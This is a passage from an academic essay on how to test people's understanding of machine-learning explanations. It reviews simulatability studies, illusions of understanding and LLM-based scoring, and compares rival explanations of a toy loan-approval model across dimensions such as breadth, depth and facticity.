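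The last apartments in the test were unusual. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who had seen the formula corrected this mistake less than people who had not. In the fourth experiment, the difference nearly disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. So an explanation can help someone predict a model's output while making them less likely to notice when the model is wrong.

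In these experiments the formula stayed on the screen during the test. This makes it hard to tell what people have learned, and some explanations give away the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020) avoided this problem with two tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In the forward test, people studied explanations of some inputs and then predicted the model's outputs for others. In the counterfactual test, people saw an input, its output and an explanation, and predicted the model's output for an altered version of the input. In both tests, people made predictions before and after seeing the explanations. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so people could not do well by always giving the correct answer for each input.

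Hase and Bansal's 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave over 2,100 answers. The models rated film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped in any test. On the income data, LIME raised participants' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71 per cent. Explanations that compared the input with a typical example raised their accuracy in the counterfactual test by about 10 points, from an average of 63 per cent. But Hase and Bansal made twenty comparisons, and about one in twenty would look significant by chance even if no explanation helped. With so few participants, they could also have missed real improvements.

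One of their examples shows a weakness in the test. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the explanation, an anchor, was the word "bittersweet". In the altered version, "bittersweet" became "teary" and two other words changed. The anchor applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet", so someone who had grasped it would have said that it no longer applied. But the test made everyone choose between positive and negative, so it could not give credit for that answer.

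In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested separate groups with and without explanations, because people who take a test twice may improve through practice. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of 723 who passed their screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with a network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some also saw heat maps of the five studied images, made by one of six attribution methods. A control group saw maps that had nothing to do with the network.

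The maps helped most when the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the last round, people correctly predicted 63 per cent of its answers without maps and 84 per cent with maps from Grad-CAM. The maps helped less with two families of leaves, where SmoothGrad raised accuracy from 79 to 86 per cent. No method made a significant difference with two species of fox from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

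Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not which features of those parts matter. If a map highlights the snow behind a husky, the viewer can guess that the network is using the presence of snow, but if it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. In support of this, the methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Scores for faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people, and the most faithful methods were often among the least useful.

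Faithfulness may still matter to users, because the methods also differed in other ways, such as how cluttered their maps looked. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only correctness in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people line graphs with highlighting meant to mark the stretch where a simulated AI had supposedly recognised a pattern. The highlighting overlapped with the true stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. Everyone practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without it.

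People did worse when the highlighting was 70 or 55 per cent correct than when it was 100 per cent correct, but no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Small errors in a heat map may therefore do little harm to users, though the study does not show exactly how much error they can tolerate. When the highlighting was less correct, fewer people succeeded, rather than everyone doing slightly worse. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance, which fits the idea that people need to know what matters as well as where it is.

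Some people who had accurately predicted the AI's labels described the wrong pattern when asked at the end what it used. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that researchers should ask people to state the rule as well as make predictions.

### Illusions of understanding

People often overestimate how well they understand a mechanism. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and answered questions about them, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Afterwards, most rated their original understanding lower than they had at first. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the names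 of capital cities, and for procedures and film plots.

They suggested that people mistake what they can see for what they know. Someone looking at a bicycle can see how the pedals turn the wheel, but may not realise that they couldn't draw the chain from memory. A heat map or a list of scores could have the same effect, which is another reason to remove the explanation before the test.

Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for this illusion in explainable AI in 2021. They showed a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP scores for individual predictions to 40 people in a supervised study and 107 more online. People rated their own understanding of the model lower after the researchers tested them on it. The group also found that people drew wrong general conclusions from local attributions, so at least some of the earlier confidence was misplaced.

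Ratings are therefore weak evidence about explanations. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its answer. For film reviews, an increase from 4 to 5 went with a change in prediction accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points. A display that combined several kinds of explanation got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions. In the 2026 study by Baer and colleagues, self-ratings were related to accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. People who use explanations of real models rarely know how correct those explanations are, so they can't tell whether their own confidence is justified.

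In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett extended the idea to AI-assisted science, arguing that scientists who rely on AI tools may believe they understand a subject more deeply than they do. They also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit their tools. For example, a team that looks for signs of a disease by studying heat maps of X-rays will miss a sign that appears only in blood. Messeri and Crockett did not measure how common these illusions are, but the second one suggests a useful test question: "What would you like to know about this subject that you could not learn from the explanation?"

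### Scoring explanations with a language model

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers have started to give the test to language models instead. *ConSim (2025)*, a paper led by Antonin Poché, describes a procedure with three phases:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a general explanation of the model it will have to predict.
2. It sees examples of that model's predictions, with or without explanations of them.
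3. It predicts the model's outputs for new inputs.

The score is the share of correct predictions. If the score is higher with an explanation than without one, the explanation apparently provided useful information.

Poché, working with another team, later found serious problems with this method. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with four language models and several tasks, such as guessing someone's profession from a short biography. Most explanations improved the scores only slightly. One version of the prompt included just the task and the names of the possible answers, so the language model knew nothing about the classifier it was supposed to predict. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so always giving the true answer would have scored 50 per cent. Yet the language model scored over 70 per cent on several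 datasets, so it must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both models.

The content of the explanations sometimes seemed not to matter. One explanation of how a model recognised dentists included teeth and dental qualifications. Another listed only words such as "Professor" and "Ph.D." as evidence against the answer "dentist". Both led to the same average score of 71 per cent in a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons.

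*ConSim* replaced the names of the answers with labels such as "Class_1" to stop language models from solving the task directly. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different problem by writing a useless explanation that only revealed which profession each label stood for. It scored higher than every real explanation they compared it with. They recommend including such an explanation as a check, using more cases that the explained model gets wrong, and trying several language models.

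All four language models were fairly small, and larger ones may make better use of explanations. The results also don't prove that the models ignored the explanations entirely, and explanations helped most on a difficult task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. But even a language model that used explanations perfectly would be a questionable substitute for a person, because it could apply a thousand rules when a loan officer wouldn't read that many. Automated scores can help filter out explanations that contain no useful information, but researchers still need to test the rest on people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) takes this more careful approach, testing whether a language model's explanations of itself help both people and language models predict its behaviour.

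### A benchmark with degrees

Most of these studies measure one ability. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose testing three. How well someone understands a phenomenon depends, on their account, on how complete their information about it is, how well they can explain it, and how many relevant questions about changed circumstances they can answer correctly. Each ability has its own kind of question, which can be adapted to the loan model:

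- **What-questions** ask for information. Which inputs does the model use?
- **Why-questions** ask for an explanation. Why did the model approve this applicant and refuse that one? Examiners should vary the comparison, so that a memorised answer won't do.
- **What-if questions** ask about changes. Would a guarantor have changed the decision? What would happen if the lender stopped collecting postcodes?

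The score is a weighted count of correct answers. Experts in each field would write the questions and decide what score counts as understanding in a given context. Barman and colleagues want to combine the tests into a Scientific Understanding Benchmark for people and machines. So far the benchmark is only a proposal, intended mainly for the natural sciences.

They assume that anyone who can answer what-if questions should also be able to answer why-questions. In Baer's study, some people predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern, which suggests that this assumption is wrong, at least for simple predictions. Reporting the three scores separately would therefore be safer than adding them up.

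Barman and colleagues also improve on a test that Mario Krenn and colleagues suggested in 2022 for whether an AI understands a scientific theory. The AI teaches the theory to a student, and a referee questions both. The AI passes if the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations. Barman and colleagues object that the AI could also pass if both explanations were equally bad. They would instead test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions on the same material, and test the AI separately.

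A loan officer can be tested on an explanation of a model the way a student is tested on a lesson. The officer answers some questions, studies the explanation and then answers new questions. To rule out practice effects, a second group of officers should take both tests after seeing the same examples with no explanation.

### Could someone pass without understanding?

People seem to be able to give correct answers without understanding. A loan officer could memorise all eight rows of the loan model's table and predict every decision without noticing that a guarantor and a favoured postcode have the same effect. Similarly, Elgin's driver from Kansas obeys the law on red lights only because traffic frightens her.

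Barman and colleagues reply that understanding is an ability and that we should judge it by what people can do. Teachers ask students questions rather than inspecting their brains, and if the answers are good across a wide enough range, they conclude that the student understands. Barman and colleagues think we should treat machines the same way. They see no reason why understanding should require one particular mechanism, unlike critics such as Luciano Floridi, who deny that language models understand anything because they don't reason as brains do.

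The reply works better for large models than for small ones. Nobody can memorise a million combinations of inputs, so someone who correctly predicts the model's decisions on a random sample of new cases must be using some general rule. That rule could still be wrong. If nearly every applicant with a guarantor also has a favoured postcode, an officer who thinks the model ignores guarantors will rarely make a mistake. The examiner should therefore look for cases where the likely wrong rules lead to different predictions from the right one, such as an applicant with a stable income and a guarantor but no favoured postcode.

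Asking the officer to state the rule would also expose the mistake. Ability theorists can accept this, since stating a rule is also an ability. They and their critics still disagree about whether someone could have all the relevant abilities and lack understanding, but an assessor doesn't need to settle that. Baer and colleagues hold that predicting well is evidence of understanding, though no single ability captures it completely, and this seems sufficient in practice.

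Other philosophers doubt that understanding requires such abilities. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti (2023) argue that neither grasping nor making novel predictions is a reasonable condition for ideal understanding. Kelp's example of an omniscient being that understands everything but can't use its knowledge supports the same doubt. Even if they are right about ideal understanding, the users of explanations are ordinary people, and their answers are usually the best evidence of what they understand.

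People can also fail a test despite understanding the model. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the explanations, because they could not look back at the examples while making predictions. Colin and colleagues let people consult earlier examples during the test to reduce this problem. Slow reading or a dislike of numbers may also lower a person's score, so it helps to ask the same thing in more than one way.

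### What the scores show about each dimension

The choice of questions determines which dimensions of understanding a test can measure.

| Dimension | Useful questions | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Predictions for inputs from the whole range that matters | How the person would do on kinds of input the test left out |
| Depth | Effects of changing several inputs together or, for engineers, of removing a component | How the model computes its outputs, if the questions were only about inputs |
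| Facticity | Cases where the explanation and the model disagree | Whether the explanation is faithful in other cases |
| Weighting | Which factor to check first, and why one applicant was refused and another approved | What the person will attend to in everyday work |

Depth is the easiest to overestimate. Anyone who can add can predict nearly every output of the network that does clock arithmetic without knowing that it uses circles. Facticity is hard to test because a test compares the person's predictions with the model's outputs, and people can predict well from a partly wrong explanation or from what they already knew. Researchers therefore have to check the explanation against the model separately, even when its readers predict well.

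None of these questions tests what reason the person has to trust the explanation. The officer who checked the surrogate against the full table could get the same score as the one who took the vendor's word for it, if the vendor had also supplied a note about exceptions. The examiner would have to ask how they know the rule is right and how they would check whether it still holds after the next update.

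Even a test of breadth depends on how the examiner chose the cases. Hase and Bansal filled half of their test with the model's mistakes, which is a good way to stop people from relying on the true answers. But a model that is right 95 per cent of the time in everyday use is wrong in only 5 per cent of cases, so a person who scores 70 per cent on such a test might predict the model much better at work simply by expecting it to be right.

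## Comparing explanations when the dimensions disagree

One explanation may cover more of a model while another makes fewer mistakes, and a lender that can show its staff only one has to choose. The choice is easy if one explanation is at least as good as the other on every dimension and better on at least one, which decision theorists call dominance. The lender can then choose the dominant explanation without deciding how much accuracy it would give up for more breadth.

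But dominance leaves many pairs of explanations unranked. Suppose ties never occur and success on each dimension is independent of success on the others. The chance that one of two explanations is better on all four dimensions is then 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. If the recipient's grasp and reasons count as two more dimensions, the chance falls to one in 32. It may be even lower in practice, because methods with more breadth often have less depth.

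### Four explanations of the loan model

The loan model is small enough to show when dominance works and when it doesn't. The ratings below assume that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Explanation | Breadth | Depth | Facticity | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rule: approve if stable income, otherwise refuse | 8 of 8 inputs | connects nothing, since it has one feature | wrong about 1 of 8 | puts income first, ignores the rest |
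| Two-of-three rule: approve if at least two advantages, otherwise refuse | 8 of 8 | combines all three features | wrong about 1 of 8 | treats all three as equally important |
| Guarantor rule: approve if stable income and guarantor | 2 of 8 | combines two features | never wrong | treats income and guarantor alike, ignores postcode |
| Full rule: approve if stable income and either guarantor or favoured postcode | 8 of 8 | combines all three features | never wrong | income is essential, the other two can replace each other |

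The full rule dominates each of the others. The guarantor rule is more accurate than the income rule and the two-of-three rule but much narrower, so it neither dominates nor is dominated by either of them.

The income rule and the two-of-three rule are harder to compare. Each wrongly approves one kind of applicant. The income rule approves people whose only advantage is a stable income, and the two-of-three rule approves people who have a guarantor and a favoured postcode but no stable income. The two-of-three rule is deeper, so it dominates unless the income rule has better weighting. It does if we consider only which feature comes first. If we compare Shapley values, the two rules tie, since (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) are equally far from the model's values of (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). So even dominance can depend on how an assessor measures a single dimension.

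A lender that had only these two rules would do better to combine them than to choose between them. The income rule correctly rejects everyone without a stable income, and the two-of-three rule correctly rejects everyone with fewer than two advantages. Approving only the applicants whom both rules approve gives exactly the full rule. This works because both rules err only by approving too many people, which can't be seen from their scores of seven out of eight.

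The scores also depend on the mix of applicants. Suppose 30 per cent of real applicants have only a stable income and 2 per cent have only a guarantor and a favoured postcode. The income rule then agrees with the model on 70 per cent of applicants and the two-of-three rule on 98 per cent. A manager who used the income rule to forecast approvals would overestimate the approval rate by 30 percentage points, compared with two points for the two-of-three rule. But for the 2 per cent, only the income rule gives the right answer.

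### What a weighted sum has to assume

To rank every pair, an assessor could score each dimension, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. Morales Carbonell, in *Understanding Attribution*, writes out such a formula for a theory with two dimensions, how much a person grasps and how firmly. With the four dimensions used here, it would be:

score = *w*₁ × breadth + *w*₂ × depth + *w*₃ × facticity + *w*₄ × weighting

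The formula needs a number for every dimension, a common scale for the numbers, and a set of weights. The common scale causes more trouble than one might expect. In the earlier example with eight equally common kinds of applicant, suppose only breadth and facticity count, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The income rule scores 1 for breadth and 0.875 for facticity, and the guarantor rule scores 0.25 and 1. The income rule therefore has the higher weighted total, 0.9 compared with 0.85.

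Suppose instead that 50 per cent accuracy counts as zero facticity, because a rule that is right half the time is no better than tossing a coin. The income rule's facticity then drops to 0.75, while the guarantor rule's stays at 1. The guarantor rule now scores higher, 0.85 to 0.8, although the weights and the rules are the same and both scales seem reasonable.

A weighted sum also assumes that enough of one merit can always make up for the lack of another. On the original scale, with a weight of 0.9 on breadth, a rule that got every applicant wrong would score 0.9, while the guarantor rule, which is never wrong, would score 0.325. If two dimensions overlap, as breadth does with one sense of depth, the sum counts the same merit twice.

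A single score can mislead even when it measures only one thing. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used LIME to explain a prediction by a decision tree whose rules they could read. When they replaced three randomly chosen features with a nonsense value, LIME's score for how well it fitted the tree rose from 0.13 to 0.39. Yet the explanation was worse, because it now presented some of the evidence for the prediction as evidence against it, or the reverse.

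They doubt that anyone could build one benchmark for all kinds of explanation. Instead, they propose a set of measures that researchers can use to pick a few explanations to test on people. To narrow the choice, a researcher can usually discard an explanation if another one dominates it and is just as easy to follow. The researcher then tests the remaining explanations, which form the Pareto frontier.

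Morales Carbonell would let the context determine which dimensions count and how much. One task might require only accuracy, and another both accuracy and coherence. An assessor could get the same result by giving some dimensions a weight of zero, but Morales Carbonell objects that this requires a complete list of possible dimensions in advance. With only four to six dimensions, the two approaches differ little. Either way, the assessor needs to know how the recipient will use the explanation before scoring it.

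### A rejected applicant, an auditor and a developer

Suppose an applicant whose only advantage is a stable income asks why the model refused her. The income rule is useless to her, since it implies that she got the loan. The two-of-three rule correctly implies that she was refused, and that a guarantor would have changed the decision. For an applicant with a guarantor and a favoured postcode but no stable income, the income rule gives the correct decision and the two-of-three rule doesn't.

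If a loan officer had to give the same incomplete rule to every rejected applicant, the guarantor rule would probably be the best choice, although it covers the fewest inputs. It doesn't strictly explain any refusal, but anyone who meets its conditions will get the loan. At worst it requires too much, as when an applicant in a favoured postcode looks for a guarantor she doesn't need. The full rule avoids this problem and explains the refusal, so it is better still for anyone willing to read a slightly longer rule.

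An auditor can't learn from the income rule or the guarantor rule whether addresses affect decisions. The two-of-three rule shows that the postcode can matter, but it exaggerates the effect, because it implies that a favoured postcode would help someone with a guarantor and no stable income. The auditor needs the full rule, which limits the effect to people with a stable income and no guarantor. A rule can agree with the model in most cases and still miss this effect. If only 2 per cent of applicants got their loans because of their postcodes, a rule that never mentioned postcodes could agree with the model on the other 98 per cent.

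A developer has to predict what will happen if someone changes the model. From the full rule, she can work out that if the lender no longer favoured any postcode, the only people to lose their loans would be those with a stable income, a favoured postcode and no guarantor. She could also use the guarantor rule as an automatic check, since a retrained model that broke it would have changed how it treats the safest applicants. But if the model were a network, she couldn't work out from any of the four rules which component to repair.

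The full rule works well for all three people partly because it is so short. A complete rule for a model with twenty features might fill many pages, and an applicant could understand her own case better from one narrow rule that she can follow. So an explanation can have better content than the alternatives in every respect and still give a particular reader less understanding.

### Why there is no mechanical procedure

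Baumberger doubts that a theory of degrees could ever let us calculate how well someone understands something. His reasons are ones that Thomas Kuhn gave in 1977 when he discussed how scientists choose between theories:

- Terms such as "grasp" and "answers to the facts" are open to interpretation and need further definition.
- No procedure reliably determines how well someone meets a criterion.
- Usually nobody can state exactly, and for every context, how much each criterion should count, which trade-offs are acceptable and how much of each is enough.

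A scientist who needs reliable regional projections should accept a climate model that is harder to grasp if it fits the facts better, but a teacher should often prefer a model that students can use.

The loan model supports his worry about interpretation, since two reasonable ways of measuring weighting led to different verdicts. It also shows that measuring isn't always the problem, because an assessor can count all the income rule's mistakes and still not know whether it is better than the guarantor rule.

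A reviewer of Baumberger's paper objected that his definition leaves too many cases undecided. For example, it doesn't determine who has the better understanding when one person has a better grasp of her theory and another has a theory that fits the facts better. Baumberger wants the definition to stay reasonably close to ordinary usage. If people ordinarily have a clear view about many such pairs, it is hard to tell whether a definition that leaves them undecided is close enough.

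Baumberger agrees that the weighing of criteria needs more work. For now, he suggests setting the weights to match our intuitive judgements about who understands better in a given context. Using the same judgements to show that the definition matches ordinary usage looks circular. He answers that we can divide the judgements, as scientists divide data when they adjust a model on one part and test it on the rest.

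The reply removes the circularity, but the test's value depends on which judgements we hold back. Baumberger's example uses pairs of people who differ on only one criterion. Such pairs can show whether a criterion belongs in the definition, but not whether its weight is right, because any positive weight gives the same verdict. To test the weights, we also have to hold back some mixed cases, in which each person does better on a different criterion. A lender could ask experienced auditors to compare twenty pairs of explanations, set the weights using ten of the pairs and see whether they predict the verdicts on the other ten. Even weights that passed this test would only reproduce the auditors' judgement, which might be poor. When researchers asked people to choose between conflicting feature attributions, many chose whichever one matched their intuition.

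### How much understanding is enough

Often the lender only needs to know whether its staff understand the model well enough, which doesn't require a complete ranking. Baumberger says this threshold depends on the context, and describes two ways of setting it. We can set a separate minimum for each of his conditions, so that someone with a badly wrong theory doesn't count as understanding the subject, however well they can use the theory. Or we can set a minimum for commitment and one joint minimum for grasp, fit to the facts and justification, so that strength in one of these three can make up for weakness in another. Separate minimums seem safer for explanations of models, because they rule out the broad but completely false rule that scored so well in the weighted sum.

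Kelp sets the threshold for understanding by the task that matters in the context, so it can be very low. When we talk about small children, answering a few easy multiple-choice questions may be enough. In a similar, earlier example from Daniel Wilkenfeld, teachers may truthfully say that a pupil understands the geography of Scotland, while a committee hiring a professor would have to say that a candidate who knew exactly as much does not understand it.

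This is a practical way to avoid choosing weights. If a manager has to forecast approvals to within five percentage points, the two-of-three rule is accurate enough at 98 per cent, and the income rule falls far short. If the task is to explain individual refusals, neither rule is enough. However, someone still has to choose the task, and a threshold doesn't rank two explanations that both pass. Kelp deliberately offers no precise account of degrees that would rank them.

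That choice depends partly on what people care about. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, argues that non-epistemic values, meaning values other than truth and understanding, affect when we should say that someone understands. She treats understanding as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. How many of these questions a person must be able to answer to count as understanding depends on the stakes. Readers of a news website can understand why it recommended an article if they are told only that people like them enjoyed it. Someone who gets a doctor's name from a similar system must be able to answer more questions about how it works, because a mistake could kill them.

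Sullivan thinks personal stakes matter too. Zoe and Thijs both use a website that recommends apartments because "users like you" were interested in them. Thijs has months to find somewhere and has never heard of biased algorithms, while Zoe needs a home soon and knows that such systems sometimes filter people by race or nationality. Sullivan concludes that Zoe needs to know more than Thijs to count as understanding her recommendations.

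It isn't clear that stakes explain the difference. Zoe seems to be asking a different question, whether her nationality affected the results. Anyone who asked it would need the same information, however much time they had. The comparison between news and doctor recommendations is better evidence that stakes matter, because both users ask the same question. But one could still say that both understand their recommendations equally well, and that the patient should be more careful about acting on hers. This disagreement is hard to settle by considering how we use the word "understand". An assessor can avoid it by reporting what a person can answer separately from the standard the situation requires. People with different values can then disagree about the standard without disputing the results.

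The kind of explanation a person needs also depends on values. Sullivan compares COMPAS, the tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, with an imaginary model that predicts cancer. Suppose both use postcodes, and the postcode is in fact associated with higher risk in both cases. A doctor can reasonably explain an extra screening by saying that people in that area have more cancer. But a judge can't satisfactorily explain denying parole by saying that people in the area commit more crimes, because the prisoner can object that the decision should depend on what he himself would do. The statistics may be equally good in both cases, but fairness requires the judge to connect them to the individual.

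Some explanations serve purposes other than understanding. Sullivan points out that an online shop may explain its recommendations to make customers trust it or buy more, and can test an explanation by counting sales. An explanation can pass this test without being true of the recommendation system. If a lender judged its explanations by how few rejected applicants complained, the income rule might beat the full rule for applicants without a stable income, because the income rule doesn't mention postcodes. The lender should keep this result separate from breadth and facticity, since the number of complaints doesn't measure understanding.

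### Explanatory virtues as another checklist

Researchers who study the insides of networks instead have to choose between rival accounts of the same computation. Two groups recently analysed networks trained on the same mathematical task and proposed incompatible mechanisms, both apparently well supported. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi mention this case in *Evaluating Explanations*, where they propose a longer checklist for deciding which account to prefer.

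Their scheme begins with an entry test. An explanation has to be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. Explanations that pass are then judged by their virtues, which are properties that supposedly make an explanation more likely to be true. Some are familiar, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity. Others include:

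- **Unification**, connecting many different observations and not just predicting each one separately.
- **Fruitfulness**, success with data that were unavailable when the researchers devised the explanation.
- **Being hard to vary**, so that no small change would improve the explanation.
- **Lawfulness**, appealing to general principles about neural networks.

They use the seasons to illustrate what makes an explanation hard to vary. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter visits the underworld. The myth predicts one winter a year, but it would do so equally well with a different goddess who was sad for a different reason. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to vary, because each detail helps explain why it is summer in Australia when it is winter in Athens.

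The formal version defines accuracy as the probability of the data if the explanation is true, and gives each explanation *E* the value:

log(accuracy of *E*) − complexity of *E*

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this value. When an assessor measures both terms in bits, the formula specifies how much gain in accuracy offsets a given loss of simplicity, which the weighted sum did not.

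But the rate can give odd results. Suppose we state the two-of-three rule with its error rate of one in eight. The probability it gives to the model's eight outputs is (7/8)⁷ × 1/8, or about 0.05, so recording them takes 4.3 bits. Adding "including a stable income" would correct the rule, but storing even one letter picked at random from the alphabet takes more than 4.3 bits, so the uncorrected rule would probably score better under the formula. With 1,000 applicants and a 2 per cent error rate, the correction would save about 141 bits and could well be worth making. The result therefore depends on the amount of data and on how we write the rule down, but not on whether the mistakes matter to anyone, so the formula would not help the auditor.

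The longer checklist helps rule out explanations that are complete but unhelpful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a full record of every step a network takes on an input. This record passes the entry test and is perfectly accurate, but it is enormously complex, treats each input separately and predicts nothing new. They conclude that simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most, and that an explanation without them can hardly be good, which in effect sets a separate minimum for each. They also warn against relying on one virtue alone, citing Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo's analysis of conspiracy theories, which unify remarkably many facts but only by adding a great deal of complexity.

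The scheme has two serious gaps as a replacement for the four dimensions. If the loan model were a network, all four rules would fail the entry test, because they describe its outputs and not the causal steps that produce them. The scheme therefore provides no way to choose which rule to give a rejected applicant. It also leaves out the recipient. It measures simplicity by an explanation's length or the number of things it mentions, but a short explanation may still be hard for a particular person to use.

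Its published ratings are also for methods rather than individual explanations, and are based on which virtues each method rewards. Circuit analysis rates well for making testable claims but poorly for unification, since researchers mostly study one circuit at a time. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about a network's accuracy, are rated as especially promising. But a highly rated method can still produce a bad explanation, as happened with the proofs that guaranteed almost nothing.

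The scheme also requires judgement. *Evaluating Explanations* allows researchers to trade virtues against one another according to their purpose, and describes the choice of an explanation as value-laden. The scheme is most useful for comparing two accounts of a network's computation that fit the existing evidence equally well. Researchers can then look for an experiment where the accounts predict different results, and prefer the one that predicts the actual result without a new exception.
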